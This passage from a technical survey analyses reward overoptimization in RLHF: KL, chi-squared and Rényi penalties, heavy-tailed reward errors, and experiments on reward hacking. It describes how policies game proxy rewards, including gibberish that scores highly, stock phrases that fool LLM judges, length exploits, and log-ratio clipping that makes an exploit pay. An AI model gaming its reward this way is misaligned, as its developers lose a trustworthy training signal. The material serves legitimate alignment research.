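Defenders of distance limits reply that an uncertainty estimate is also learned from data and can fail in the same places as the reward model. Pan and colleagues guarantee their ranges on the assumption that new responses resemble the held-out ones, and they acknowledge that large changes in the policy may make the ranges unreliable.

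A KL budget limits how often the predicted reward ranges can miss the true reward. Suppose they miss 10% of the time on held-out responses from the reference policy. If the misses all fall on certain responses, a policy that gives only those responses can be just 2.3 nats from the reference, and its ranges will always miss. With a budget of 0.02 nats, the miss rate cannot exceed about 16%.

But such a small budget also leaves the policy little room to improve. Wang and colleagues' best policy was 32 nats from its starting point. At that distance, a KL budget guarantees nothing about the ranges, and the only dependable check is new evidence about the policy's current responses.

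Many reward corrections therefore still limit how far the policy moves from the original model. The ensemble method of Barla and colleagues amounts to maximizing a worst-case reward with a KL penalty. Fu and colleagues use a small KL penalty alongside PAR, and Wolf and colleagues get their best results by returning to the original model in every round.

Staying close to the reference in one stage of training does not guarantee safety in the next, however. Contrary to a common assumption, *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that more conservative training on a fixed dataset can increase reward hacking once the model starts learning from its own responses. This finding concerns conservatism in the earlier stage and does not rule out using a limit that stays in force during the later one.

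## Whether heavy-tailed errors and low-KL exploits occur in practice

Published measurements suggest that open reward models give light-tailed scores to ordinary text. But samples of a practical size cannot rule out rare exploits, and a targeted search has found meaningless text with very high scores. Overoptimization is common in experiments, with or without a KL penalty. It usually seems to happen because reward errors are largest where true reward is low, which can be true even if the errors are not heavy-tailed. The penalty that training code applies can also differ considerably from the one in the theorems.

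### Two ways to judge a tail

A quantile-quantile (Q-Q) plot shows the sorted data against the values expected at the same ranks under a chosen distribution. If the data follow that distribution, up to a shift and rescaling, the points lie on a straight line. The exponential Q-Q plot is the most useful here because the exponential distribution is the dividing line between light and heavy tails. With the data on the vertical axis, the right-hand end of the plot bends down for tails lighter than exponential and keeps getting steeper for heavy tails. The few points at that end matter most but are also the noisiest.

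The Hill estimator measures how fast a power-law tail falls. It takes the k largest values in a sample and averages the logarithm of each one divided by the next largest value below them:

H = (1/k)·[log(x₁/x_{k+1}) + … + log(x_k/x_{k+1})].

For a tail that falls like t^(−a), this average is close to 1/a, so a tail of t^(−3) gives about 0.33. Analysts plot H for many values of k and look for a flat stretch. For light tails, H approaches zero as k shrinks relative to the sample size.

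This test has two weaknesses for reward models. First, it detects only power laws, because H also drifts towards zero for lognormal and Weibull tails, which are heavy enough to make a KL budget ineffective. Second, H changes when we add a constant to every value, even though this doesn't change the preferences that Bradley-Terry scores predict. For the top 500 of 30,000 exponential values with rate 1, H is about 0.20. Adding 5 to every value lowers it to 0.10, and subtracting 2 raises it to 0.35. The Q-Q plot avoids this second problem because adding a constant shifts the plotted points without changing the shape they form.

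### What random samples show

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling with 7 billion. Both had done reasonably well on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by the chat model Llama 2 7B, each starting from five random tokens.

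The OpenAssistant model's scores for random tokens were close to normally distributed. Starling's scores for Llama-generated texts were also close to normal, and their exponential Q-Q plot bent downwards while their Hill estimate did not stabilize. Starling's scores for random tokens were less clear, because their upper tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, the exponential Q-Q plot had one outlier, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 among the highest values.

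Kwa and colleagues consider that last result consistent with a light tail. Exponential data can indeed give the same number, but the result is equally consistent with a power law of exponent 5. They reasonably give more weight to the texts from Llama, because a chat model is a much more realistic reference policy than a random token generator. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed Rényi budgets for RLHF, likewise describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompt.

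All these tests measure the proxy reward U, but the theorems about true reward concern the error X. Kwa and colleagues note that U could be light-tailed while X and V are both heavy-tailed and cancel out, though they think this unlikely. Such cancellation seems more plausible if the reward model gives ordinary scores to a few disastrous responses.

A light tail also does not guarantee good results. In their work on best-of-n sampling, Huang and colleagues separately plotted the scores that four reward models gave to a small model's correct and incorrect answers to one school mathematics problem. The plots show which kind of answer gets the highest scores, though they are not a formal test of the tails. For the best of the four reward models, the highest-scoring incorrect answer scored below the highest-scoring correct one, so on that problem best-of-n with a large enough n always picks a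 correct answer.

The same four models had very different effects when they chose among 8,192 answers from Mistral 7B. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems:

| Reward model | GSM8K (school level) | MATH (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, 1.4 billion parameters | −12% | −20% |
| based on Gemma 2, 2 billion | +22% | +47% |
| based on Llama 3, 3 billion | +58% | +133% |
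| ArmoRM, 8 billion | +64% | +102% |

The KL divergence was at most 8 nats in every case. The model that lowered accuracy appears to be the same OpenAssistant model whose scores for random tokens looked normally distributed. The comparison is loose because the texts were different, but it suggests that optimizing against a model can easily do harm even when its scores look normally distributed.

### Why sampling cannot settle the question

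If none of 16,000 sampled responses exploits the reward model, we can be 95% confident that exploits make up less than about one response in 5,300. If their true rate is just below that limit, a policy can still produce them 1% of the time with a KL divergence of only 0.03 nats from the reference policy, or every time with a divergence of 8.6 nats.

The tail can also change shape beyond the range of the sample. For example, a reward could be standard normal except for one response in a billion, whose score comes from a Pareto distribution. This reward is heavy-tailed, so no KL budget limits it. Yet a sample of 16,000 has only a 1 in 60,000 chance of containing any of the Pareto responses, and without one, the Q-Q and Hill plots look exactly like those of a normal distribution.

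A real model has finitely many responses, so the useful measure is how much proxy reward an exploit gains per nat of KL. If a response beats the average score by r and has reference probability e^(−L), using it a small fraction p of the time raises the expected proxy reward by pr and the KL by about pL nats, a gain of about r/L per nat. The KL penalty outweighs this gain when β is well above r/L. In a heavy-tailed distribution, r/L grows without limit further into the tail. Random sampling can measure r/L only for L up to about 10, so measuring it at larger L requires a search.

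### Searching for high scores

Kwa and colleagues used an automated search that repeatedly swaps tokens to find texts with high Starling scores. The best text after 1,000 rounds scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for texts generated by Llama. Its log-probability under Llama was −1,339.7, which is about 10 nats per token and close to what random tokens would get.

Now take a policy that returns this text 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Its KL divergence is about

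0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.7) = 13.35 nats,

and its average reward rises by 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.019. (Kwa and colleagues print a gain of 0.026, which comes from adding the two scores instead of subtracting them.) For normally distributed rewards, the same 13.35 nats could raise the average by 5.2 standard deviations. The exchange rate of the exploit is 0.0014 per nat, so a penalty with β of 0.01 or more easily deters it.

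This is good evidence about the text the search found, but weaker evidence about other texts. The search maximized the score without penalizing improbability, so it was likely to end up with an extremely improbable text. A search for low-KL exploits would maximize the score minus β times the improbability, which is roughly what KL-penalized training does. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search all of the 10²⁰⁰⁰-plus possible sequences and that stronger methods might find a heavier tail.

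Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) later found much higher scores in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. Their method, TOMPA, trains a language model to produce text that a reward model will rate highly, whether or not the text means anything. Their main target was an 8-billion-parameter reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2. It gave GPT-5's answers to 100 prompts an average score of 17.5. The gibberish averaged 33.6 in one version of the experiment and 43.8 in another, where all 800 samples scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

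Random token sequences averaged −3.4, and none beat GPT-5's answers. A text therefore does not score highly just because it is meaningless, and a large random sample like the one Kwa and colleagues scored would probably have missed these texts. The texts show how poorly random samples can represent the highest scores, but they do not establish a heavy tail, because a score of 44 is finite and we do not know how improbable the texts were.

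It also provides no evidence about low-KL exploits, because Zhang, Huo and colleagues turned the KL penalty off. The gibberish scored about 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers. By a rough calculation, if it ran to 2,000 tokens and added 10 nats of KL per token, as Kwa and colleagues' text did, a penalty with β above 0.0013 would outweigh that advantage. But the texts were repetitive, and language models predict repetition well, so the KL may have been lower. At 1 nat per token, β would have to exceed 0.013. When Zhang and colleagues ran a version of the attack with a KL penalty of β = 1, a second reward model's scores still rose and then fell.

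### Cheap exploits with ordinary rewards

The clearest candidates for low-KL exploits are features common in normal text, which a policy can adopt while adding only a few nats of KL divergence. Zhang, Huo and colleagues review earlier attacks showing that a short stock phrase, or even a single punctuation mark, can make a language model judge give a bad answer a high score. Reward models also tend to favour long answers and flattering ones.

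Suppose the reference policy adds a certain phrase to one answer in a thousand, and the phrase raises the score from 0 to 1. Adding it every time costs only 6.9 nats. With β = 0.1, the best KL-penalized policy adds it 96% of the time. The reward is bounded and has the lightest possible tail, and the exploit gains 0.14 per nat, about 100 times as much as the text that Kwa and colleagues found. (The two reward scales differ, so this ratio is only a rough guide.)

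Errors like this one resemble the coverage failures that motivate a chi-squared penalty. They are easier to correct than extreme errors because the phrase soon appears in samples from the tuned policy, and new human labels on those samples can reveal the error.

### The gold-model experiments

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of overoptimization in 2022, starting from GPT-3 models that OpenAI had tuned on human demonstrations. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, labelling the response it scored higher as the preferred one in each of 100,000 pairs. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy with best-of-n or PPO.

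They described gold reward as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: R = d·(α − β·d)
reinforcement learning: R = d·(α − β·log d).

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is not the penalty coefficient. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for the best-of-n curve and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for the reinforcement learning curve. The best-of-n curve returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and the reinforcement learning curve does so at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

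Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger proxy models and proxies trained on more data led to less overoptimization, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

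They also varied the KL penalty, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. Gold reward depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. At a given divergence, the penalty raised proxy reward without measurably raising gold reward. A larger penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve of gold reward against divergence, so it had the same effect on gold reward as stopping the run early.

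In theory, the optimal penalized policy has the highest proxy reward available at its KL divergence, but the objective does not favour true reward over error. A developer who needs to limit the KL divergence can therefore use either a penalty or early stopping, but both require some independent way to tell when true reward has peaked.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. PPO also slows the drift from the starting model by limiting how far each update can move from a recent version of the policy. For reasons they could not explain, this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. They left the explicit penalty out of all their other runs.

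The gold standard is itself a learned reward model, so any text that both it and the proxy overrate counts as an improvement. Gao and colleagues note that real reward models may share many errors, and the scores given to gibberish suggest that even a strong gold model may score a wide range of text wrongly.

Gao and colleagues' proxy scores also provide some evidence about tails. Under both methods, proxy reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to √KL, as it would if rewards were normally distributed. Between 6 and 10 nats of best-of-n, the highest score would rise by about 30% with a normal distribution but would nearly quadruple with a tail of t^(−3). Gao and colleagues could not fit the proxy scores precisely, but a near-quadrupling would have been hard to miss.

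### Overoptimization with light tails

If the scores are light-tailed, the fall in gold reward needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues noted that if the error were independent normal noise, gold reward would always rise with proxy reward. Since gold reward fell, they concluded that the proxy must have become less accurate as the policy moved away from the proxy's training data.

Kwa and colleagues likewise suspect that error and true reward depend on each other, but they mention two other possibilities. Better searches might reveal heavy tails in open reward models, or OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors that the open ones lack. The proxy scores that Gao and colleagues report are some evidence against the second possibility.

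Answer length gives an example of how dependence can produce the observed curve. Let z be an answer's length in standard deviations from the reference policy's average, and suppose z is normally distributed. The proxy rewards only length, so U = z. True reward also rises with length at first but falls when answers become tedious, so let V = z − 0.2z². The error is then 0.2z², which is light-tailed, and proxy and true reward have a correlation of 0.96.

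The optimal KL-penalized policy shifts the average of z to some value m at a cost of m²/2 nats. Proxy reward rises by m and true reward by m − 0.2m²:

| KL (nats) | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 3.1 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| 12.5 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 18 | 6.0 | −1.20 |

Since m = √2·d, the gain in true reward equals d·(1.41 − 0.4d), the same form that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n. Their curve can therefore arise without extreme scores, from only an error that grows as the policy moves away from its data. The match does not prove that length or anything like it caused their results.

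Kwa and colleagues suggest looking for reward models whose errors are unrelated to what people care about. High-scoring responses would then be no worse than others, even if the errors remained.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO and related methods train on a fixed set of comparisons and never use a reward model to score new responses, so training cannot encounter an extreme score. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that these methods still overoptimize.

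They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven penalty strengths, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. They tested three losses that depend on m, the difference in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected responses. DPO's loss always falls as m grows. SLiC's loss is max(0, 1 − m), which stays at zero once m reaches 1. IPO's loss is (m − 1)², which rises again if m goes above 1.

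With every loss, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Many runs with weak penalties did best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. DPO and SLiC performed alike, while IPO kept the KL divergence lower and overoptimized less. With the largest model, IPO's win rate declined little or not at all. SLiC did no better than DPO, which suggests that removing the incentive to separate the responses further is not enough. IPO may do better because it pulls the separation back towards a fixed target.

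Gao et al.'s formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well, so these data can't be used to distinguish the two formulas.

Rafailov and colleagues also studied how much of a policy's implicit reward depends on answer length. Length explained more of the implicit reward in small models than in large ones, and more under tight KL budgets than under loose ones. They suggest that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget relies on the simplest features that distinguish good responses from bad. A tight budget therefore limits the total change in the policy, but a larger share of that change may go toward a crude feature such as length. Correcting for length in the loss changed the win rate at each KL divergence but did not prevent overoptimization.

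The implicit reward's accuracy in ranking held-out pairs gave almost no information about the quality of the policy. This is a practical problem for developers because ranking accuracy is one of the few measures available without new labels. The result also fits the coverage account, since accuracy on the dataset is a poor guide to responses outside it.

### The penalty that training applies

Computing the KL divergence exactly would require summing over every possible response, so implementations estimate it from samples during training. The simplest estimate is the average of log w, the log density ratio. Some implementations subtract β·log w from each response's reward. Others add a KL estimate to the training loss and differentiate it, which can have a quite different effect.

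The reason is that differentiating an estimate on fixed samples ignores how the policy's changes affect which responses appear. The gradient of log w on a sampled response is the gradient of log π, and its average under π is always zero, because probabilities sum to one. A penalty of this kind adds noise but on average no pull towards the reference policy. Here are three possible estimates, assuming that the samples come from the current policy:

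| Estimate for one response | Average value | Average gradient when used as a loss |
|---|---|---|
| log w | reverse KL | zero |
| (log w)²/2 | close to reverse KL when w is near 1 | that of the reverse KL |
| 1/w − 1 + log w | reverse KL | that of the forward KL |

The last estimate is never negative and is usually less noisy than log w near the reference policy. Used as a loss, however, it penalizes the forward KL, which barely depends on how rare an exploit was under the reference policy. Suppose a policy gives a certain response half the time. The reverse KL is 6.2 nats if the response's reference probability was 10⁻⁶ and 16.6 nats if it was 10⁻¹⁵, but the forward KL is 0.69 nats in both cases. The logged estimate of the reverse KL would look normal even though training applied a different penalty.

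*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) reports that this is a known problem. It cites Shah and colleagues (2025), who found that several common estimators give biased gradients and can make training less stable. It also cites Liu and others (2025) on a bias that arises when responses come from an older version of the policy and the code does not reweight them.

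Their own theory concerns clipping. Because a few responses can have enormous log ratios, many implementations limit log w to the range from −τ to τ. The smaller range reduces noise. For rewards between 0 and 1, the error from using n prompts with K responses each is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

(1 + 2βτ)·[√(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK))].

With β = 0.1, 1,000 prompts, eight responses per prompt and 95% confidence, this is 0.19 for τ = 10 and 1.33 for τ = 100. But a smaller τ moves the clipped penalty further from the true KL divergence, and Tang and colleagues stress that collecting more data does not remove this difference.

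Clipping weakens the penalty on the responses where it is most needed, because once log w exceeds τ, making a response rarer under the reference policy no longer increases its penalty. With β = 0.1, a policy that always returns the high-scoring text that Kwa and colleagues found would normally incur a penalty of 134 for a gain of 1.9. If the code clips the log ratio of the whole response at 10, the penalty is only 1, which is less than the gain, so the exploit becomes worthwhile.

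GRPO adjusts each response's reward by subtracting the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt and dividing by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight, no adjusted reward can exceed 2.65, however high the raw score. This greatly weakens the incentive that makes heavy tails dangerous in theory, but an exploit that scores slightly above good answers still gets reinforced. The division also makes the KL penalty at a fixed β weaker, in units of the original reward, for prompts where the group's scores are close together.

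It can matter whether a KL target applies to a whole response or to each token. In the PPO run where Kwa and colleagues added an artificial heavy-tailed error, the software adjusted the penalty towards a KL target of 0.5. If that meant 0.5 nats per response, and the reference policy produced text full of "the" once in 10²⁰ samples, the tuned policy could have produced such text only about 1% of the time. The published examples suggest that such text was typical late in training. If it was, either the target applied to each token or the software failed to keep the KL near the target. A target of 0.5 nats per token would allow 128 nats over a 256-token response.

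### How researchers use the penalty

Tang and colleagues describe a KL penalty as a feature of most RLHF algorithms. Its strength varies widely in research experiments, and some leave it out:

| Experiment | Training method | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2022 | PPO | none, except in one set of runs |
| Kwa and colleagues, 2024 | PPO | adjusted towards a target of 0.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | GRPO | β = 1 in the KL runs |
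| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | GRPO with a corrected reward | none |
| Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026 | GRPO, as an attack | none |

The coefficients are not directly comparable because the reward scales and estimators differ. Wang and colleagues use a correction that grows with the KL divergence. They treat distance from the reference policy as a sign that the reward model may be unreliable, rather than as undesirable in itself.

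The case for a KL penalty also depends on where the reward comes from. GRPO's developers designed it for tasks such as mathematics, where a fixed rule can check the final answer. If the rule is exact and correctness is all that matters, there is no reward error for the penalty to guard against, though it may still help preserve the model's other abilities. Reward error becomes a concern again when the checker is a language model. Zhang, Huo and colleagues review attacks in which empty or malformed text fools such checkers, so even a reward of only 0 or 1 can be easy to exploit.

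## How chi-squared and Rényi penalties perform in experiments

In published tests, chi-squared and Rényi penalties preserve quality better than a KL penalty does when training runs too long or the penalty coefficient β is too small. The evidence that they produce a better language model is weaker. When researchers choose the best settings for each method, the gap mostly shrinks to the size of the noise, and χPO sometimes does much worse than DPO. Many of the comparisons also use the same β for penalties of very different strength, so they cannot separate the effect of a penalty's shape from the effect of its strength.

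### χPO and DPO on summarization

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. They started from Pythia 1B, a small model that had already learned to summarize, and gave both methods the same learning rate and other shared settings. GPT-4o then judged the summaries against a baseline. The table gives average win rates over three runs, with standard errors:

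| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

DPO and χPO perform indistinguishably after one training pass with β = 0.05, a standard setup for DPO. Their results differ when training is longer or β is smaller. In the two-pass runs, DPO peaked after about half a pass and then declined, while χPO kept improving before levelling off.

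DPO's collapse at β = 0.005 is far too large to be the result of bias in the judge, GPT-4o. But that bias or the choice of random seeds could easily produce the 0.7-point gap between the best χPO and DPO results. A developer who could find the best setting for each method would have gained little from χPO.

χPO also gets worse with too much training. At β = 0.05, its win rate fell by eight points between the second and fourth passes.

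### The same β is not the same penalty

Huang and colleagues also measured the KL divergence and found that χPO stayed much closer to the reference policy than DPO did at the same β. They see this as part of χPO's advantage, but DPO would also have stayed closer with a larger β.

The difference in strength is easy to estimate. Suppose training must represent a reward difference of 1 between two responses, and it has already made the rejected one half as likely as under the reference policy. At β = 0.05, χPO does this by making the preferred response 17 times as likely as before. DPO would choose the same ratio at β = 0.28. At β = 0.005, χPO's ratio is 195, which DPO would match at β = 0.17. (This uses the plain χPO loss, without the reduced power that some of the runs used.)

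χPO's two β settings correspond to DPO settings of roughly 0.17 and 0.28, both well above the values in the table. This probably explains much of χPO's robustness, since a tenfold mistake in β changes its effective strength by less than a factor of two. That insensitivity helps developers who cannot measure true reward, but the results don't show whether DPO at β = 0.2 would have done as well.

A fairer test would compare the methods at equal KL divergence. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) plots performance against KL divergence for DPO and three variants. The same plot for DPO and χPO would show whether the shape of the penalty matters.

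In theory it can. The optimal KL-penalized policy has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its KL divergence, so a chi-squared penalty can win at equal KL only by exploiting fewer of the proxy's errors. The answer-length example from the previous section shows how. There the proxy rewards length z, measured in standard deviations from the average, while true reward is z − 0.2z², which peaks at z = 2.5. Numerical integration gives:

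| KL (nats) | Proxy gain, KL penalty | Proxy gain, χ² penalty | True gain, KL penalty | True gain, χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.40 | 1.25 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| 4.2 | 2.88 | 2.68 | 1.22 | 1.41 |
| 8.0 | 4.01 | 3.80 | 0.80 | 1.09 |

The chi-squared policy does better because its answers vary less in length. At 4.2 nats, 13% of the KL-penalized policy's answers are more than four standard deviations longer than average, compared with under 1% of the chi-squared policy's. True reward still declines under both penalties once the policy moves too far. With the best β for each penalty, the gain is modestly larger for chi-squared (1.41) than for KL (1.25). If people did want the longest answers, the KL penalty would do about 7% better at 4.2 nats.

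### Does DPO apply a KL penalty at all?

DPO is an imperfect stand-in for KL-penalized training. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, argue that its loss acts as a KL penalty only near the reference policy. Let ρ be the log density ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. For small ρ, the DPO loss is about

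log 2 − βρ/2 + β²ρ²/8.

The middle term favors separating the two responses, and the last term limits that separation. If both responses come from the current policy, the average gradient of ρ² is proportional to the gradient of the reverse KL. But DPO's responses come from a fixed dataset, so as the policy moves away from that data, the limit covers less of what the policy produces. In a simulation with four possible responses, the gradient of the last term pointed in nearly the same direction as the KL gradient when β was large. When β was small, the two gradients could point in opposing directions.

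DPO's collapse at β = 0.005 may therefore be due less to the KL penalty itself than to applying it through old data. Nguyen and colleagues keep the KL penalty but multiply the loss on each pair by the product of the two responses' density ratios, so pairs that the current policy is likely to produce count for more. The product can become very large, so they cap it, which makes training steadier but the correction less exact.

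Their experiments used TL;DR and an Anthropic preference dataset. At β = 0.01, χPO was the only earlier method that avoided overoptimization, which supports Huang and colleagues' results. But the reweighted losses did better than the other methods designed to prevent overoptimization, so a chi-squared penalty is not the only remedy. However, reweighting cannot add responses that the dataset lacks.

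### A less favourable test of χPO

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, compared χPO with more than a dozen other methods on Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters. In two of their four settings, they started from a base model with light chat training and used existing preference datasets. In the other two, they started from Meta's finished chat model, sampled several responses per prompt from it, and had a reward model pick the best and worst. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on two benchmarks for following instructions, with AlpacaEval 2 adjusted for length:

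| Starting model and prompts | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | AlpacaEval 2: χPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | Arena-Hard: χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base, HelpSteer2 | 18.5% | 11.1% | 10.0% | 5.1% |
| base, UltraFeedback | 22.5% | 13.2% | 13.3% | 8.9% |
| chat, HelpSteer2 | 40.9% | 42.1% | 29.6% | 35.8% |
| chat, UltraFeedback | 44.2% | 44.3% | 38.4% | 34.7% |

χPO did much worse than DPO from the base models and about as well from the chat model. This pattern fits the objection that Barla and colleagues raised to χPO, which is that its penalty measures distance from the reference policy even when the preference data come from elsewhere. In the settings where χPO did badly, other models had written the data. Where it kept up, the data came from the reference policy, as its theory assumes.

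The starting models may also explain the result. Before tuning, the base models won only 8% and 5% of AlpacaEval comparisons, so staying close to them limited how much a policy could improve. Rashidinejad and Tian make the related criticism that all divergence penalties hold a policy near its starting point even where the data clearly show it should move. The experiments cannot separate the two explanations, because the weaker starting models always came with outside data.

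Rashidinejad and Tian also tested their own method, which scored best in most columns of their results, but χPO's 35.8% on Arena-Hard was the highest of any method in that setting.

### Correlated proxies

The comparisons above are between training losses. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties themselves, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm and choosing the best coefficient for each penalty. Their theory builds on their definition of reward hacking, which requires that proxy and true reward have a correlation r > 0 and that true reward fall below the reference policy's level.

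Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the improvement in true reward. Write ΔU and ΔV for the changes in average proxy and true reward, and σ_U and σ_V for the standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

ΔV/σ_V ≥ (1/r)·[ΔU/σ_U − √((1 − r²)·χ²)].

To prove this, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and split the proxy into r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an uncorrelated remainder. The remainder also has variance 1, so by the variance bound its average can rise by at most √χ², which adds at most √(1 − r²)·√χ² to the proxy. Any increase in the proxy beyond that must come from true reward.

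In the three-response example from the first section, r is 0.46. The best policy with χ² = 1.97 raises true reward from 0.37 to 0.72, and the theorem guarantees at least 0.56. A developer could compute this guarantee from the proxy scores and an estimate of r, without knowing the true reward of any response from the tuned policy.

The correlation r can be misleading when it comes from differences between prompts. If easy prompts get high scores from both the proxy and the true reward, r may be high even though the proxy ranks the responses to each prompt badly. The inequality still holds, but its right-hand side may never rise above zero. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem can certify an improvement but doesn't guarantee that one is possible.

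For tasks with many steps, the theorem requires the divergence between occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. Limiting the divergence between the policies' action choices is not enough. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives one response per prompt, the two divergences are the same.

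Laidlaw and colleagues tested four simulated tasks and one language model. The proxies included average traffic speed, which a policy can raise by blocking a motorway on-ramp so that cars already on the motorway move freely. The table gives the median true reward over five runs. In the simulated tasks, the penalties apply to occupancy measures:

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
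| traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Chi-squared performed best in every row, but the difference is large only for the tomato task. For the language model, the gap of 0.13 is smaller than the 0.27 standard deviation between runs with the KL penalty. The ranking also depends on what the penalty covers. When it covered only the situations a policy reached, not its actions, KL beat chi-squared on the traffic and pandemic tasks, although the KL results for traffic varied enormously between runs.

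Applying the penalty to occupancy measures instead of individual actions mattered more than the choice of divergence. On the glucose task, penalties on individual actions left true reward at about −73,000 to −75,000, no better than the reference policy, regardless of the divergence.

These are the best available results on whether chi-squared still performs better after tuning, and they suggest that its advantage for language models is small, if there is one. However, the tuning used the true reward to choose the coefficient, which a developer could not do. Chi-squared also tended to work well over a wider range of coefficients, which may matter more in practice than a small advantage at the best one.

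### Rényi penalties and artificial heavy tails

None of these experiments involved heavy-tailed rewards, so Zhang and colleagues had to create them to study them. They trained a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters against a small proxy reward model and used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true reward. Before each update, they raised the absolute value of the proxy score to a power κ of 1, 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. With κ = 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004. The order of the responses stays the same, but if the original scores have normal-like tails, the tail exponent θ falls from 2 to 2/κ, which is 0.25 for κ = 8.

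The experiments used GRPO for up to 1,500 steps, with Rényi penalties of every whole-number order α from 1 to 10, where α = 1 is KL. With κ above 1, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty while the proxy score kept rising. With α above 1, the stronger model's score rose and levelled off. Adding heavy-tailed random noise to the rewards, instead of raising them to a power, gave the same pattern.

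All the runs used β = 1, which makes the result hard to interpret. For small changes to a policy, the Rényi divergence of order α is about α times the KL divergence, so order 10 with β = 1 at first acts like a KL penalty with β = 10. The ratio shrinks for larger changes but remains substantial. In the earlier example of a 500-token text, where tuning makes one of two words modestly more likely at each step, the KL divergence is 12.6 nats, while the Rényi divergences of orders 2 and 10 are 24 and 74 nats.

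A stronger KL penalty might therefore have prevented the collapse too. Gao and colleagues found that a larger KL penalty stopped their policies earlier on the same curve of gold reward against divergence. The levelling-off under Rényi penalties could have the same cause. Zhang and colleagues also found that under Rényi penalties, the stronger model's score kept rising with the proxy score over the range they observed. This would be good evidence of a better penalty only if that range extends past the proxy scores at which the stronger model's score began to fall in the KL runs.

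GRPO complicates matters further because it limits how large any adjusted reward can be. For example, if eight responses score 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 2.0, the top two receive adjusted rewards of 1.66 and 0.93. When the scores are first raised to the power κ = 8, the top two receive 2.61 and 0.04. The artificial tail therefore makes training reinforce almost nothing except the top response in each group. This may well encourage overoptimization, but the adjusted rewards remain limited, unlike the rewards in Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

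GRPO's limit may also explain why the Rényi penalty worked at all, since with truly heavy-tailed rewards the penalized objective has no maximum.

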